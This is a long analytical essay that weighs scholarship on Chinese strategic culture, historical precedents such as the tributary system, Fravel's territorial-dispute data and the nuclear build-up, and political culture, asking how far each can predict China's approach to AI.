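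Stevens argues that Sunzi's famous remark that it is best to subdue the enemy without fighting does not contradict this, because it is one line in a book of thirteen chapters, most of which are about how to fight cleverly. Any commander would rather win without a battle. The United States hopes to do the same when it moves an aircraft carrier towards an enemy's coast.

Johnston then turned to the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), whose officials argued for generations about how to deal with the Mongols to the north. He examined their memorials, the policy papers they sent to the emperor, and again found a preference for attack. But the Ming's actions depended on their strength. The Yongle emperor personally led five campaigns into Mongolia between 1410 and 1424. In 1449 the Mongols captured one of his successors, and later emperors relied more on walls. In 1571 the court made peace and opened trade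 with the Mongol leader Altan Khan. Johnston argues that Chinese strategists prized flexibility, and that they wanted to attack but would defend or conciliate until they were strong enough.

The historian Joseph Esherick, reviewing *Cultural Realism* in 1997, admired its clarity but expected it to convince few China specialists. He noted that Johnston tended to treat any advice to hold back as a response to temporary weakness, and never considered that political preferences might have kept the army weak. If officials who disliked soldiers had underfunded the army, Confucian values would have restrained the dynasty after all. Esherick also found a footnote showing that Johnston's "offensive" category included attacks on Mongols who were raiding inside Ming territory, which most people would call defence.

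The objection about weakness is more damaging. If an official who urges attack confirms the theory, and one who urges patience is assumed to be waiting until China is stronger, nothing an official writes can count against it. *Cultural Realism* would then share the fault Johnston found in the work of the 1970s. His choice of texts may also have favoured his conclusion, since manuals for generals are likely to assume that force is useful.

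At the end of the book, Johnston cites figures that the People's Republic used violence in 72 percent of its foreign policy crises, compared with 27 percent for the Soviet Union and 18 percent for the United States. *Realpolitik with Chinese Characteristics* (Ford, 2016) describes a similar comparison, which covers 1949 to 1985 for China and 1927 to 1985 for the others. China's crises in those years were mostly close to its borders, whereas the superpowers also had crises on other continents, so the gap may partly reflect geography.

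### Power, or ideas about power?

Yuan-kang Wang's *Harmony and War* (2011) compares three explanations of Chinese security policy: Confucian pacifism, Johnston's cultural realism, and structural realism, the theory that states compete for power because no higher authority protects them. If structural realism is right, any state in China's position would have behaved in much the same way.

Wang's main cases are the Song and the Ming. The Song tried and failed to retake northern territory from the Liao empire, and in 1005 they agreed to pay it silver and silk every year. Around 1120, when the Liao were collapsing, the Song joined another northern people, the Jurchen, to attack them, which suggests that their earlier restraint came from weakness. The Ming conquered Vietnam in 1407, near the height of their power, and gave it up twenty years later after a long rebellion. Wang concludes that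 power, not Confucian pacifism, explains this record, and he expects power to guide China today as well. *Yuan-kang Wang Challenges The Myth of Chinese Exceptionalism*, from Columbia University Press, quotes his forecast that China will try to expand its sphere of influence in East Asia if its power keeps growing.

Johnston and Wang largely agree about what imperial China did but disagree about why. Chinese officials who had learned to attack when they were strong would have behaved much like officials in any state that attacks when it is strong. The Ming campaigns are therefore about equally likely under either theory, so they provide little evidence for one over the other. Johnston has conceded that the predictions overlap, but he doesn't think the simpler theory should be preferred by default, since people can learn to be ruthless just as they can learn to be peaceful.

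If China's leaders learned their realism, new experiences might change it, but if Wang is right, they will keep responding to the balance of power whatever they have read. Michael Desch's *Culture Clash* (1998), a review of cultural theories of security since the Second World War, is closer to Wang's view. It finds that such theories may usefully supplement realist ones but are unlikely to replace them.

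### The peaceful self-image

Chinese officials describe their country's past very differently. In the official version, as Ford describes it, China has been a single civilisation for 5,000 years and led East Asia through the appeal of its culture and the virtue of its rulers. Xi has suggested that Han Chinese people have no "invasion gene".

Ford, a former American official then working for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, finds little support for this in the historical record. Beijing's broadest territorial claims go back to the Yuan and Qing dynasties, when Mongol and Manchu conquerors ruled China. Admiral Zheng He sent marines into a civil war in Sumatra and took a Sri Lankan ruler back to China in chains during the early fifteenth-century voyages that Chinese officials like to cite as proof that a powerful China threatened nobody. The historian Peter Perdue, whom Ford cites, thinks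 that even the idea of peaceful cultural expansion is modern. Nationalist writers promoted it in the 1920s and 1930s to rally people against Japan, and Western scholars who had trained in China took it home.

Scobell accepts that the story is misleading but thinks most Chinese leaders sincerely believe it. *China and Strategic Culture* (Scobell, 2002) describes a "cult of defense" whose followers believe that the Chinese are uniquely peaceful, that China never seeks to dominate others, and that it fights only when attacked. They also hold beliefs that cancel these out in practice. They think wars against oppressors are just and that China has long been a victim of oppression. They will not compromise on national unification, and they see threats everywhere, at home and abroad. They also believe in "active defence", which can include striking first.

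In 1979, after Vietnam had invaded Cambodia, China invaded Vietnam and called the operation a "self-defensive counterattack". It used similar terms for its border wars with India in 1962 and the Soviet Union in 1969. Scobell therefore expects Chinese leaders to use force quite readily while still thinking of themselves as peaceful. He admits that leaders in most countries think of their own wars as defensive, but considers the belief especially strong in China. His evidence is mainly a collection of Chinese statements, with no similar collection from other countries for comparison.

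Huiyun Feng gives Confucian ideas a bigger role. Her 2007 book, *Chinese Strategic Culture and Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, uses leaders' statements to infer their beliefs about conflict and cooperation. She concludes that Mao Zedong was a realist and that Deng Xiaoping was closer to Confucian. She classifies China as a defensive realist, a state that wants security more than domination. Ford objects that she judged the leaders by what they said. Deng, who spoke of peace, also ordered the invasion of Vietnam.

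Ford describes China's strategic culture as realist "bones" under Confucian "flesh". He believes the Confucian part affects China's behavior and makes the country harder to deal with. Beijing might fight over a Taiwanese declaration of independence even if the declaration left the balance of power unchanged. Leaders who base their right to rule on their own virtue also find it hard to admit mistakes or compromise.

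Some of these disagreements are about definitions. Johnston and Scobell both find Confucian language alongside realist behaviour. Johnston dismisses the Confucian ideas as symbolic because they did not make officials less willing to attack, while Scobell says they influence China's policy because they let leaders attack with a clear conscience. Both descriptions could be true of the same government.

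Feng and Ford differ because they look at different evidence, and Deng looks more cooperative in his speeches than in his wars. Behaviour generally deserves more weight, since a leader can give a peaceful speech whatever he intends, but a handful of wars can't show what Deng wanted to do on the many occasions when he didn't fight. Ford reads that restraint as tactical too. He takes Deng's advice to "bide our time" to mean that China was waiting until it was strong, and points to its later island-building in the South China Sea. The later behaviour is better evidence than the slogan, because a weak country would have kept quiet in the 1980s whether it wanted peace or was waiting.

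### Culture as context

Colin Gray, one of the scholars from the 1970s and 1980s whom Johnston had criticised, replied in *Strategic culture as context* (Gray, 1999). He conceded that the early work, including his own, had at times been "perilously tautological". But he thought Johnston had made a worse mistake by separating culture from behaviour to test whether one caused the other. Gray compared him to a doctor who thinks that patients have entirely separable bodies and minds. People learn a culture partly by acting within it and change it by acting differently, and nobody can remove it to see what they would have done without it.

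Gray's best example is Britain, which thought of itself as a naval power but sent a huge army to France in the First World War. Someone who knew only British strategic culture would have predicted the opposite. By Gray's own account, that culture does not explain why Britain sent the army. But he argues that it survived the war, and that it explains why so many people afterwards saw mass warfare on the Continent as un-British and resolved never to repeat it.

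If Gray is right, strategic culture is more useful for interpreting what a government has done than for predicting what it will do, which is what people usually want it for. It might help an analyst understand how Chinese officials talk about an AI policy, but the analyst could not have predicted the policy from strategic culture.

Gray and Johnston do agree that one country can have several strategic cultures, and that they can change. Johnston sees elements of three in China today. The first is hyper-militarist, and draws on Maoist ideas of struggle, Leninist fears of ideological contamination and ethnic stereotypes. The second is ordinary realpolitik, whose adherents think national interests conflict but sometimes overlap, and that both force and international institutions can protect China's sovereignty. The third is more liberal, and its adherents believe that economic development usually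 benefits everyone, and that trade and institutions can keep conflict under control.

A hyper-militarist might take American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China as proof that the United States wants to destroy the Party. A realist might see them as hard bargaining by a rival, and a liberal as an expensive mistake that the two countries could still correct. A forecaster would need to know which group the leadership listens to, and can't learn that from ancient books. Johnston advises analysts to stop saying that "Chinese strategic culture is X" and to say instead that the people making decisions at a particular time have a certain type of strategic culture, which may turn out to resemble the analyst's own.

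### From ancient texts to AI policy

A conclusion about Chinese AI policy drawn from the Military Classics depends on four premises: that a stable strategic culture existed, that later generations passed it on, that it causes Chinese leaders' choices today, and that it extends to a new technology. The argument can be weak even if each premise is plausible. If, for illustration, each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 24 percent. The conclusion could still be right, but believing it would require evidence other than the classics.

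Johnston's work supports the idea of a stable culture. He found similar rankings in texts by different authors, and again in Ming memorials written centuries later. Still, seven military manuals and one dynasty's conflict with the Mongols are a narrow sample of two thousand years of empire. Peoples from beyond the northern frontier ruled some or all of China for much of that time. Scobell, who built on Johnston's work, found two active traditions, not just the one Johnston had identified.

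There is plenty of evidence that Chinese officers know the classics. Mahnken's *Secrecy and Stratagem* reports that PLA handbooks routinely refer to battles fought 4,000 years ago, and that officers give foreigners translations of the classics. Xi has echoed Sunzi's opening line about the importance of war and, according to Stevens, chose to display another of the seven classics, the *Six Secret Teachings*, on his bookshelf. But a reader can know a book without sharing its assumptions, and officers in many other countries study Sunzi too. Stevens also describes Xi as trying to reintroduce traditional culture into public life, which he would hardly need to do if everyone already took its beliefs for granted.

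Mao's case shows how hard it is to trace where a belief came from. He thought that conflict never ended and that enemies had to be crushed, views also found in the classics. He knew ancient history well enough to mock a seventh-century BC duke for being too chivalrous in battle. But as a student he had absorbed the social Darwinist idea that weak nations die out, and he later became a Marxist-Leninist. Any of these influences could have taught him that struggle was inevitable.

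Showing that culture causes leaders' choices is harder still. The best evidence would be a case in which leaders had a realistic alternative and rejected it because of something they took for granted. The French army between the world wars comes close. In 1928 France cut military service to one year. The army could have paid for armoured forces and knew German ideas about using them, but its officers were convinced that short-service conscripts were fit only for defence, so they planned for a defensive war. The Germans had attacked successfully with reservists in 1914, so the French could have reached a different conclusion.

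Historians can make this argument about France because they have its archives, training manuals and officers' memoirs. They have no comparable record for Xi's China. Stevens would like to show that Chinese leaders draw on the classics when they make decisions, but thinks no one can do so while their system is so closed. Scobell says that many studies of strategic culture, including his own, lack proof of causation.

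A constant culture also seems insufficient to explain when the People's Republic has gone to war. In its first thirty years, China fought large wars in Korea and Vietnam and a smaller one with India. In the 47 years since it invaded Vietnam, it has fought nothing on that scale, although it has had deadly clashes, such as with Vietnam over a reef in 1988 and with India in the Himalayas in 2020. If the culture stayed the same, something else must explain the change, such as different leaders, a trading economy or more dangerous opponents.

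The premise that strategic culture extends to AI is the weakest of the four. Johnston's three questions concern military force, and most uses of AI in China's factories, hospitals and offices have nothing to do with it. Even if we knew exactly how Xi would answer them, we would not know whether he would rather use scarce chips for industrial software or for training a larger model. The answers might help predict how he would react to an American lead in military AI. A leader who believed that conflict was constant and zero-sum would probably be alarmed. But a structural realist would expect any government in China's position to be alarmed, so we could not conclude from his reaction that culture had caused it.

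The cult of defense may have a more modest use in interpreting Chinese promises about military AI. If Chinese leaders sincerely think of nearly everything their armed forces do as defensive, a promise to use military AI only for defense would reveal little about how they would use it, because even an honest promise could allow a first strike.

The Chinese classics are too flexible to support a forecast. Sunzi's advice to win without fighting could equally well justify racing for an overwhelming lead in AI, hiding China's weaknesses, or signing an agreement with Washington to gain time. People who already see the Chinese as patient, Go-playing strategists can take any of these policies as confirmation, and so exaggerate how different Chinese thinking is.

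Chinese military thinking has also changed in response to new weapons. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 showed that Mao's lightly armed infantry would stand little chance against Soviet tanks with air support. In 1991 the Gulf War showed how precisely American forces could strike from a distance. Stevens traces China's new military guidelines of 1980 and 1993 to these two wars. If AI changes warfare as much as tanks and precision weapons did, Chinese officers may learn more from the next war fought with it than from Sunzi.

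## Arguing from historical precedent

People who distrust the ancient books may still argue from Chinese history. To predict what Xi will do with AI, they cite the fact that British warships forced China to open its ports, that Ming emperors expected foreign envoys to kneel, or that Mao's scientists built an atomic bomb in a very poor country. The events are real, but there are three ways to forecast from them, and each needs its own kind of support.

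A writer can treat the past as a cause, arguing that an event left behind an institution or a memory that still affects decisions. This requires showing how the institution or memory survived, and what leaders would have done without it. A writer can also draw an analogy, arguing that one case resembles another and so should turn out the same way. This works only if the two cases share whatever produced the outcome. Finally, a writer can use a base rate, which is how often China has done something in a particular kind of situation. This requires a complete list of those situations, including the ones in which China didn't do it. The new case also has to belong on the list, and conditions can't have changed much since the earlier ones.

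The First Opium War of 1839–42 could be used in three kinds of argument from precedent, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. One writer might argue that defeat by Britain taught Chinese officials to value technology, and that their successors still do. Another might compare American chip controls to the treaties that Britain imposed. A third might count how often Chinese governments have given in to foreign pressure since the war.

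### The tributary order

Under the Ming and Qing dynasties, foreign rulers who wanted good relations with China sent envoys with gifts. The envoys kowtowed to the emperor and went home with presents, titles and permission to trade. In 1968 the American historian John King Fairbank based a model of relations between East Asian states on these customs. Others have since used it to predict that a powerful China will want its neighbours' deference more than their land.

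The political scientist David Kang is a leading defender of this view. He has counted only two wars between China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan from 1368 to 1841. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he described a system of stable states that were unequal in power but respected their differences. He said dynasties in this system nearly always fell to rebellion or decay, not invasion. The interviewer then asked about an exception, the Mongol conquest of the Song.

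Kang's count depends on which countries and wars he includes. The Qing invaded Korea in 1636, before they had conquered China, and later invaded Burma four times and Vietnam once. They also fought the Zunghars, a Mongol confederation in Central Asia, on and off for decades before destroying it in the 1750s. The Zunghars were not a Confucian state, so those wars don't appear on a list of wars between Confucian states. Millward (2023), in *Sinicisation, the Tribute System and Dynasties*, argues that the tribute system is one of three ideas that Beijing's official history uses to justify territorial expansion and the assimilation of non-Han peoples.

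If the tributary analogy holds for AI, Beijing will offer its neighbours cheap models and data centres and expect deference in return. It may well do so, but so might any government with technology to sell. The United States has no tributary tradition, yet in July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export American chips, models and software as a package. Better evidence would be behaviour that a normal exporter would avoid. Ming emperors often gave envoys presents worth more than the tribute they received, because they cared more about the ceremony than the profit. The comparison would look much stronger if Beijing gave away valuable AI and got only ceremonial respect in return, rather than markets, data or diplomatic support.

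### The century of humiliation

Chinese writers call the period from the First Opium War to the Communist victory in 1949 the century of humiliation. Foreign powers repeatedly defeated China and made it sign "unequal treaties" that gave them land, ports and legal privileges. Many commentators argue that because China suffered when it was technologically weak, its leaders will never accept second place in AI and will try to recover whatever the country lost.

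Territory is a good test of whether past humiliation dictates Chinese policy, because the treaties took almost 2 million square kilometres from the Qing. M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) that the People's Republic had accepted the general boundaries the treaties created in its many border settlements, except in Hong Kong and Macao. If humiliation dictated policy, China's largest territorial claim ought to be to the parts of Russia that once belonged to the Qing, yet Beijing has signed agreements that leave them in Russia.

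Leaders have also emphasized the memory of national humiliation more at some times than at others. Under Mao, schools taught modern history mainly as a story of revolution and victory. The political scientist Zheng Wang has shown how the emphasis moved to humiliation in the 1990s, when the leadership began a patriotic education campaign after the Tiananmen protests. The campaign has presumably affected what younger officials believe, but it also shows that politicians can choose how to use the past.

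People in China have also drawn different lessons from national humiliation. Late Qing reformers saw it as a reason to study abroad and buy foreign machinery, while Mao at times saw it as a reason to do without foreigners. The memory of humiliation could be used to justify racing the United States in AI. It could also help Xi sell an AI deal at home, since he could present an agreement between equals as the opposite of the unequal treaties. That memory may be a better guide to how Beijing would react to the tone of an American proposal than to whether it wants what is being proposed.

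### Aims inherited from the Qing

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), a study of Party newspapers and speeches, makes a more careful argument for continuity. It describes a "trans-dynastic" identity and holds that almost every major issue Beijing cares about today goes back at least to the nineteenth century. It argues that China's core aims predate both the 1949 revolution and Xi, and have not expanded as the country has grown more powerful. Kang and colleagues therefore reject predictions that China would take Taiwan and then move on to the Philippines. If they are right, overtaking the United States in AI would not much change what China wants.

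One objection is that the Qing had no settled idea of the China that Beijing now claims to have inherited. At its height, their empire was about twice the size of the Ming's. *From alien land to inalienable parts of China* (Li, 2022) uses maps and scholars' writings to trace how Qing possessions became Chinese territory. Seventeenth-century scholars drew China's limits around the provinces where Han people lived, while the court's atlases showed an empire with internal divisions but no outer border. Reforming officials such as Wei Yuan and Gong Zizhen did not describe the empire's whole landmass as China until the early nineteenth century. Late in that century, some Han nationalists still thought Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan lay outside China.

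The regime and the meaning of sovereignty have changed as well. The Qing mostly governed the frontiers through local leaders, who kept a good deal of autonomy in exchange for loyalty, whereas the Communist Party set out to rule the frontiers directly. Both have cared about Tibet, but the Qing emperors wanted Tibetan leaders to be loyal, while the Party wants Tibetan children taught in Mandarin.

Beijing's territorial claims also differ from the Qing's. Beijing recognises the independence of Mongolia, which was once part of the Qing empire. In 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Communists would support Taiwan's struggle for independence from Japan. Beijing also claims islands and reefs in the South China Sea that, according to Fravel, no claimant, including China, had ever administered when the disputes began.

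A modest version of the argument still holds despite these objections. Very different Chinese governments have worried about Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong. But a government can keep an old concern and act on it in new ways. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues wrote letters in reply to the study, one of which criticises it for seriously overlooking China's open clashes with its neighbours.

Historians also disagree about whether to call the Qing expansion imperial. *Overlapping Histories, Co-produced Concepts* (Jenco and Chappell, 2020) explains that many historians in North America do, while others, particularly in China, see it as nation-building, much like Europe's. In China the answer has political consequences. Made in China Journal's *Securitising History* (2024) describes how two prominent historians at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences attacked a British Museum exhibition for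 failing to present the Qing as unambiguously Chinese. Since the Party promotes the idea of continuity, its account of the past is not independent evidence about its aims.

AI has no counterpart among the Qing's concerns. The trans-dynastic claim might help predict where Beijing would use any power that AI gave it, with Taiwan far more likely than the Philippines, but not how much Beijing would sacrifice to get that power.

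### Counting territorial disputes

Fravel's research provides an unusually careful base rate. He listed every territorial dispute China was involved in between 1949 and 2005, including the quiet ones, and recorded whether China offered a substantial compromise. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2008) did the same for the use of force.

| Type of dispute | Number | China offered a compromise | China used force |
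|---|---|---|---|
| Land borders | 16 | 16 | 3 |
| Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| All disputes | 23 | 17 | 6 |

China usually settled for less than half of the disputed land. It took about 6 percent of the land it disputed with Nepal and 18 percent with Burma. It used force 16 times in the six violent disputes, but it seized less than 3 percent of all the territory it had contested.

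Fravel attributes the compromises to trouble at home. Minorities with weak ties to the new state lived along most of China's land border, and neighbouring countries could shelter rebels or turn them away. He traces China's concessions to periods when the leadership felt insecure: after the revolt in Tibet, the failure of the Great Leap Forward, the Tiananmen protests and separatist violence in Xinjiang. At such times, the leadership valued a good relationship with a neighbour more than a strip of mountainous land.

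He attributes China's use of force to a weakening of its position in the dispute itself. On land, China fought India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, which were strong enough to challenge its hold on territory. It also fought where it held little or nothing of what it claimed. In July 1954 Mao told the Politburo that China had to find a way to stop the United States and Taiwan from signing a defence treaty. That September the army began shelling Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan's government. The United States and Taiwan signed the treaty anyway in December.

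A base rate can depend heavily on which cases are counted. China offered to compromise in 74 percent of its territorial disputes, including every dispute over a land border but none over Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macao. A forecast of its Taiwan policy based on the overall rate would be badly wrong.

Fravel's count also leaves out the 1979 invasion of Vietnam, because China was not fighting for territory, and most clashes involving less than a battalion or its naval equivalent. The size rule would exclude many of the recent confrontations between coast guards in the South China Sea. The pattern may have changed since his data end. *Things Fall Apart* (Fravel 2015) describes how China undid some of its earlier diplomatic success by asserting its maritime claims.

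His numbers can't be applied to AI, because nobody can say which row of the table AI belongs in. Two governments can divide a valley and mark the line, and each can then see whether the other crosses it. A lead in AI would be much harder to divide, because it might grow by itself and a laboratory could conceal it. A neighbour could also close its border to rebels in return for a Chinese concession, but it is unclear what comparable help Washington could give.

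Fravel's explanations might apply to AI better than his numbers do, though only as hypotheses. If AI threatened the Party's control at home and an agreement with the United States would reduce the threat, his work on compromise suggests that Beijing would be more willing to bargain. The United States could also be pulling further ahead in AI that same year, and if China expected its own position to get steadily worse, his work on force suggests that Beijing would take more risks.

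### Science as national rescue

In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026), who studies China at Yale Law School, argues that the country's approach to AI comes from two historical inheritances: a belief that science rescues the nation, and a state that has long tried to keep society visible and under control.

Kang Youwei was a reformer who fled China after the Empress Dowager Cixi ended the Hundred Days' Reform of 1898. Others blamed Chinese culture for the country's decline, but Kang, after travelling through Asia, Europe and America, blamed its lack of material power. He wrote that China should send students abroad, then use what they learned in industry, machinery and the navy. Bequelin sees Deng Xiaoping's programme after 1978 as essentially the same prescription. Deng treated science and technology as a productive force that would drive agriculture, industry and defence. Later shocks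 strengthened China's desire for technological independence. In 2001 an American spy plane made a forced landing on Hainan Island, and the data on board showed how much the United States could intercept. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance.

The other part concerns what officials call "managing society". The Song dynasty grouped households for taxation and control, and the Qing revived the system with uneven results. The Party has used residents' committees, personal files, cameras and, more recently, small neighbourhood grids with their own monitors. Bequelin argues that because the Party claims to lead everything, Chinese people also expect it to answer for what AI does to society.

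Deng's view of technology clearly resembles Kang Youwei's, but that doesn't establish that Kang influenced him. Deng could have learned to value technology from Marx, or from watching Japan, Taiwan and Singapore grow rich. The Cultural Revolution also interrupted the tradition for a long time, as the government closed schools and universities across the country. The evidence for continuity is better after 1978, when the same institutions kept funding research and training engineers.

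Bequelin's account predicts that Beijing will spread AI through the economy and keep it under political control. Zilan Qian's simpler explanation, that China has many factories and few advanced chips, also predicts this spread. If chips became plentiful, the two explanations would predict different uses for them. Most of the new chips should still go to industry and public services if the preference for practical use is deeply rooted in Chinese history, but many more should go to training frontier models if the preference comes from scarcity.

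Even the belief that science can rescue China allows more than one forecast. Greer, in *Xi Jinping's Plan to Save China Through Science*, also thinks that China's leaders see science as the answer to the country's problems. But he thinks their central task is to build an industrial and scientific system that can push humanity to new technological frontiers. A leader who thinks falling behind nearly destroyed China could reasonably put AI into every factory or devote the best chips to the most advanced model.

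Bequelin's argument about responsibility leads to a more distinctive prediction. If AI began to destroy large numbers of jobs, Chinese leaders would find it harder than American ones to blame technology or the market, so they should intervene sooner. But any authoritarian government that feared unrest might do the same, so earlier intervention would be better evidence of a difference between China and the United States than of the influence of Chinese history.

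### Two Bombs, One Satellite

The favourite precedent of Chinese advocates of a national push for AI is Two Bombs, One Satellite, the Mao-era effort to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. (The "two bombs" are nuclear bombs and missiles, whose Chinese names end in the same character.) China began work on the bomb in 1955 with Soviet help, which ended in 1960. In 1962 the Party created a special commission under the premier, Zhou Enlai, with the authority to make ministries cooperate. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970.

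Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI research institute in Beijing, has proposed to China's top political advisory body that AI research be given the same rank, according to *After Dark*, from the anonymous website Plain Sight. His proposal suggests that AI did not yet have that rank at the time.

The bomb programme pursued a goal that other countries had already shown to be possible, and a test would prove success. The state was the only customer and employed all the scientists. AGI, by contrast, has no agreed definition, and private companies that need paying customers do most of China's frontier work. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes Chinese AI policy as a division of labour between the central government, provinces and cities, whereas a single commission directed the bomb programme.

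The two models predict different things. A programme like the one that built the bomb should have one body that can override ministries and companies, a common pool of scarce chips, and leading researchers who stop publishing. A decentralised industrial policy should produce many competing firms, local subsidies and much waste. The reports that DeepSeek staff have handed in their passports would fit a secret national programme, but also a government that only feared losing talented people to foreign companies.

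Outsiders could miss a secret state programme to train a frontier model. In August 1964 American intelligence had photographs of China's nuclear test site but judged that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, because it thought China lacked the necessary nuclear material. China tested one on 16 October. Still, training a frontier model requires far more computing hardware than anyone had to hide in 1964, and companies would notice if the state took their chips.

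The precedent is also a poor guide to how well such a drive would work, because people remember it for its success. China spent much of the 1970s developing a large airliner, the Y-10, and gave it up a few years after its first flight. Bequelin recounts that a private company founded in 1984 also quickly overtook state projects to make computers handle Chinese characters, and that ministries became some of its first customers.

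### The nuclear arsenal

Nuclear restraint has been one of the longest-running patterns in Chinese security policy. On the day of its first bomb test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads each, but in 2020 the Pentagon still put China's total in the low 200s.

Scholars had a good explanation for China's small nuclear arsenal. In 2010 Fravel and Evan Medeiros argued that Mao, Deng and their successors saw nuclear weapons as a way to deter attack and resist blackmail, not to win wars. For that, a few weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate were enough. Political turmoil had also kept the armed forces from developing more ambitious plans. Others pointed to a defensive strategic culture. Poverty alone could not explain the restraint, because the arsenal stayed small for years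 after China could afford a larger one.

In March 2020, China began building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 320 silos in all. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China had about 620 warheads by July 2026. The Pentagon also puts the total in the low 600s and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, publishes tables that summarise work by the same researchers, so its figures are not a separate confirmation. The Pentagon's estimate and the researchers' own are not wholly independent either. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's number only by assuming that up to 160 warheads are meant for the new silos.

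One explanation for the build-up is that China's aim has stayed the same while the threat has grown. More accurate American missiles could destroy more of a small arsenal, and missile defences might stop some of the surviving missiles, so China would need more weapons to be sure it could retaliate. The location of the new silo fields, out of range of American conventional cruise missiles, fits this explanation. Kristensen and colleagues also cite work by Fravel and two co-authors to argue that the silos and rapid-launch drills do not necessarily mean a more aggressive posture.

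American commanders tend to think China's aim has changed. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes an air force general who called the build-up part of "a broader project to reshape the Indo-Pacific". Some officials have said that China wants to match or surpass the United States. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that it will, since even 1,500 warheads, the highest American projection for 2035, would be less than half the current American stockpile. But China would not need as many warheads as the United States to deter it from defending Taiwan. A third possibility is that Chinese leaders think a larger arsenal strengthens China's position in the world, whether or not they have a particular war in mind.

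Much of the evidence, including the silos, fits all three explanations. Future plutonium production may be better evidence. China probably has enough nuclear material for about 1,000 warheads, but it would need more to add another thousand by 2035. It would have to keep building warheads to match the United States, but might stop at some point if it wanted only a secure ability to retaliate. Two new reactors on the coast of Fujian could supply the plutonium, though China says they are civilian and some experts consider the design a very inefficient way to make weapons material. According to the Pentagon's latest report, warhead production has slowed. This slightly favours the more limited aims, unless the cause is corruption in the missile force, Xi's purge of its commanders or some technical problem.

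Forecasters have erred in both directions. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020. Both figures were much too high, and the Federation of American Scientists had good reason to warn that such projections were usually inflated. But anyone who dismissed the Pentagon's 2021 forecast of 700 deliverable warheads by 2027 because of those errors would have missed a real change.

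In 2019, after 55 years of restraint, an analyst could have estimated the chance that it would continue by using a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule is for cases in which we know only how long a pattern has lasted. It assumes that the pattern has the same chance of ending every year, and that we begin with no idea what that chance is. If the pattern has lasted *n* years, the probability that it will last another *m* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For 55 years of restraint and the next ten, this is 56/66, or 85 percent. So even without knowing about silos, the analyst should have allowed about a 15 percent chance that restraint would end within a decade. The true uncertainty was probably greater, because a few leaders chose restraint and their successors mostly left that choice alone, so the 55 years were not 55 separate decisions.

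The scholars who attributed China's nuclear restraint to its doctrine may have been right about the doctrine. In late 2025 Beijing repeated that it would never use nuclear weapons first and would keep its forces at the minimum level its security required. It has never said how many weapons that is. If the aim was always to be able to retaliate, it could justify 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 a few years later.

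China's AI policy could change in the same way. Suppose its leaders' lasting aim is never to be at another country's mercy. As long as they think the most advanced models matter only moderately, they might concentrate on putting AI to use. If they came to think that those models would decide the balance of power, the same aim could lead them to race to build them. China's national AI plans go back only to 2017, so any pattern in them is at most nine years old. Laplace's rule gives a nine-year-old pattern a one in three chance of ending within five years.

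## Political culture and political institutions

A pattern only nine years old would be easier to trust if it had a much older cause. One possible cause is political culture, the attitudes to authority, order and legitimacy shared by many people in a society or in its elite. It differs from strategic culture, which concerns conflict and force. A people could defer to authority at home without having any particular view of war. Political culture also differs from institutions, the organisations and rules that determine who makes decisions and what happens to people who disobey.

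Culture and institutions are easy to confuse because they can produce the same behaviour. A provincial governor who carries out an order from Beijing that he thinks is foolish may do so because he grew up believing that people should obey their superiors, or because he knows the Party will choose his next job. His obedience alone doesn't show which reason is correct. It would help to see what people with his upbringing do under different rules.

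### The classic claim about authority

The American political scientist Lucian Pye argued in *The Spirit of Chinese Politics* (1968) that Chinese children learned to be in awe of distant, powerful fathers, and that as adults they expected the same total authority from magistrates and emperors. After the empire fell, no leader had enough power or moral standing to meet that expectation. People therefore rejected their leaders while demanding more authority from them. Pye called this an "authority crisis" and thought it had held back China's modernisation.

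Solomon (1971), in *Mao's Revolution and the Chinese Political Culture*, drew on interviews with mainland-born Chinese living in Taiwan and Hong Kong. He concluded that their upbringing had left no middle ground between obedience and open defiance, so adults feared disorder (*luan*) and wanted a strong authority to prevent it. In Solomon's view, Mao's skill lay in directing people's suppressed anger at chosen enemies. Solomon later worked for Henry Kissinger at the National Security Council, and the book's publisher advertised it as a factor in America's China policy.

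If they were right, Chinese leaders would want to supervise any technology that might cause disorder, and most of the public would approve. But ChinaFile's *Pekinology*, a 1968 review, identified a serious flaw in Pye's theory. Pye described the Chinese as ambivalent about authority, aggression and the outside world, so the Red Guards' attacks on the Party in the Cultural Revolution confirmed his theory, but continued obedience would have confirmed it too. *Pekinology* concluded that his ideas were "of almost no use whatever" and suggested that he might have the causation backwards, since families could be copying the state.

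Solomon's interviews at least gave him evidence about attitudes that was separate from the political events he wanted to explain. But he interviewed no peasants, who made up most of China's population. ChinaFile's *Bringing Up the Red Guards*, a review of his book, also criticizes him for treating Confucianism as the whole of Chinese tradition and leaving out Taoism, Buddhism and the popular stories of rebels and clever stratagems that Mao loved. Another review, *Mao, Solomon and the Problem of Social Science*, argues that he failed to understand the role of legitimate protest in traditional China. Such protest would be the middle ground he thought was missing.

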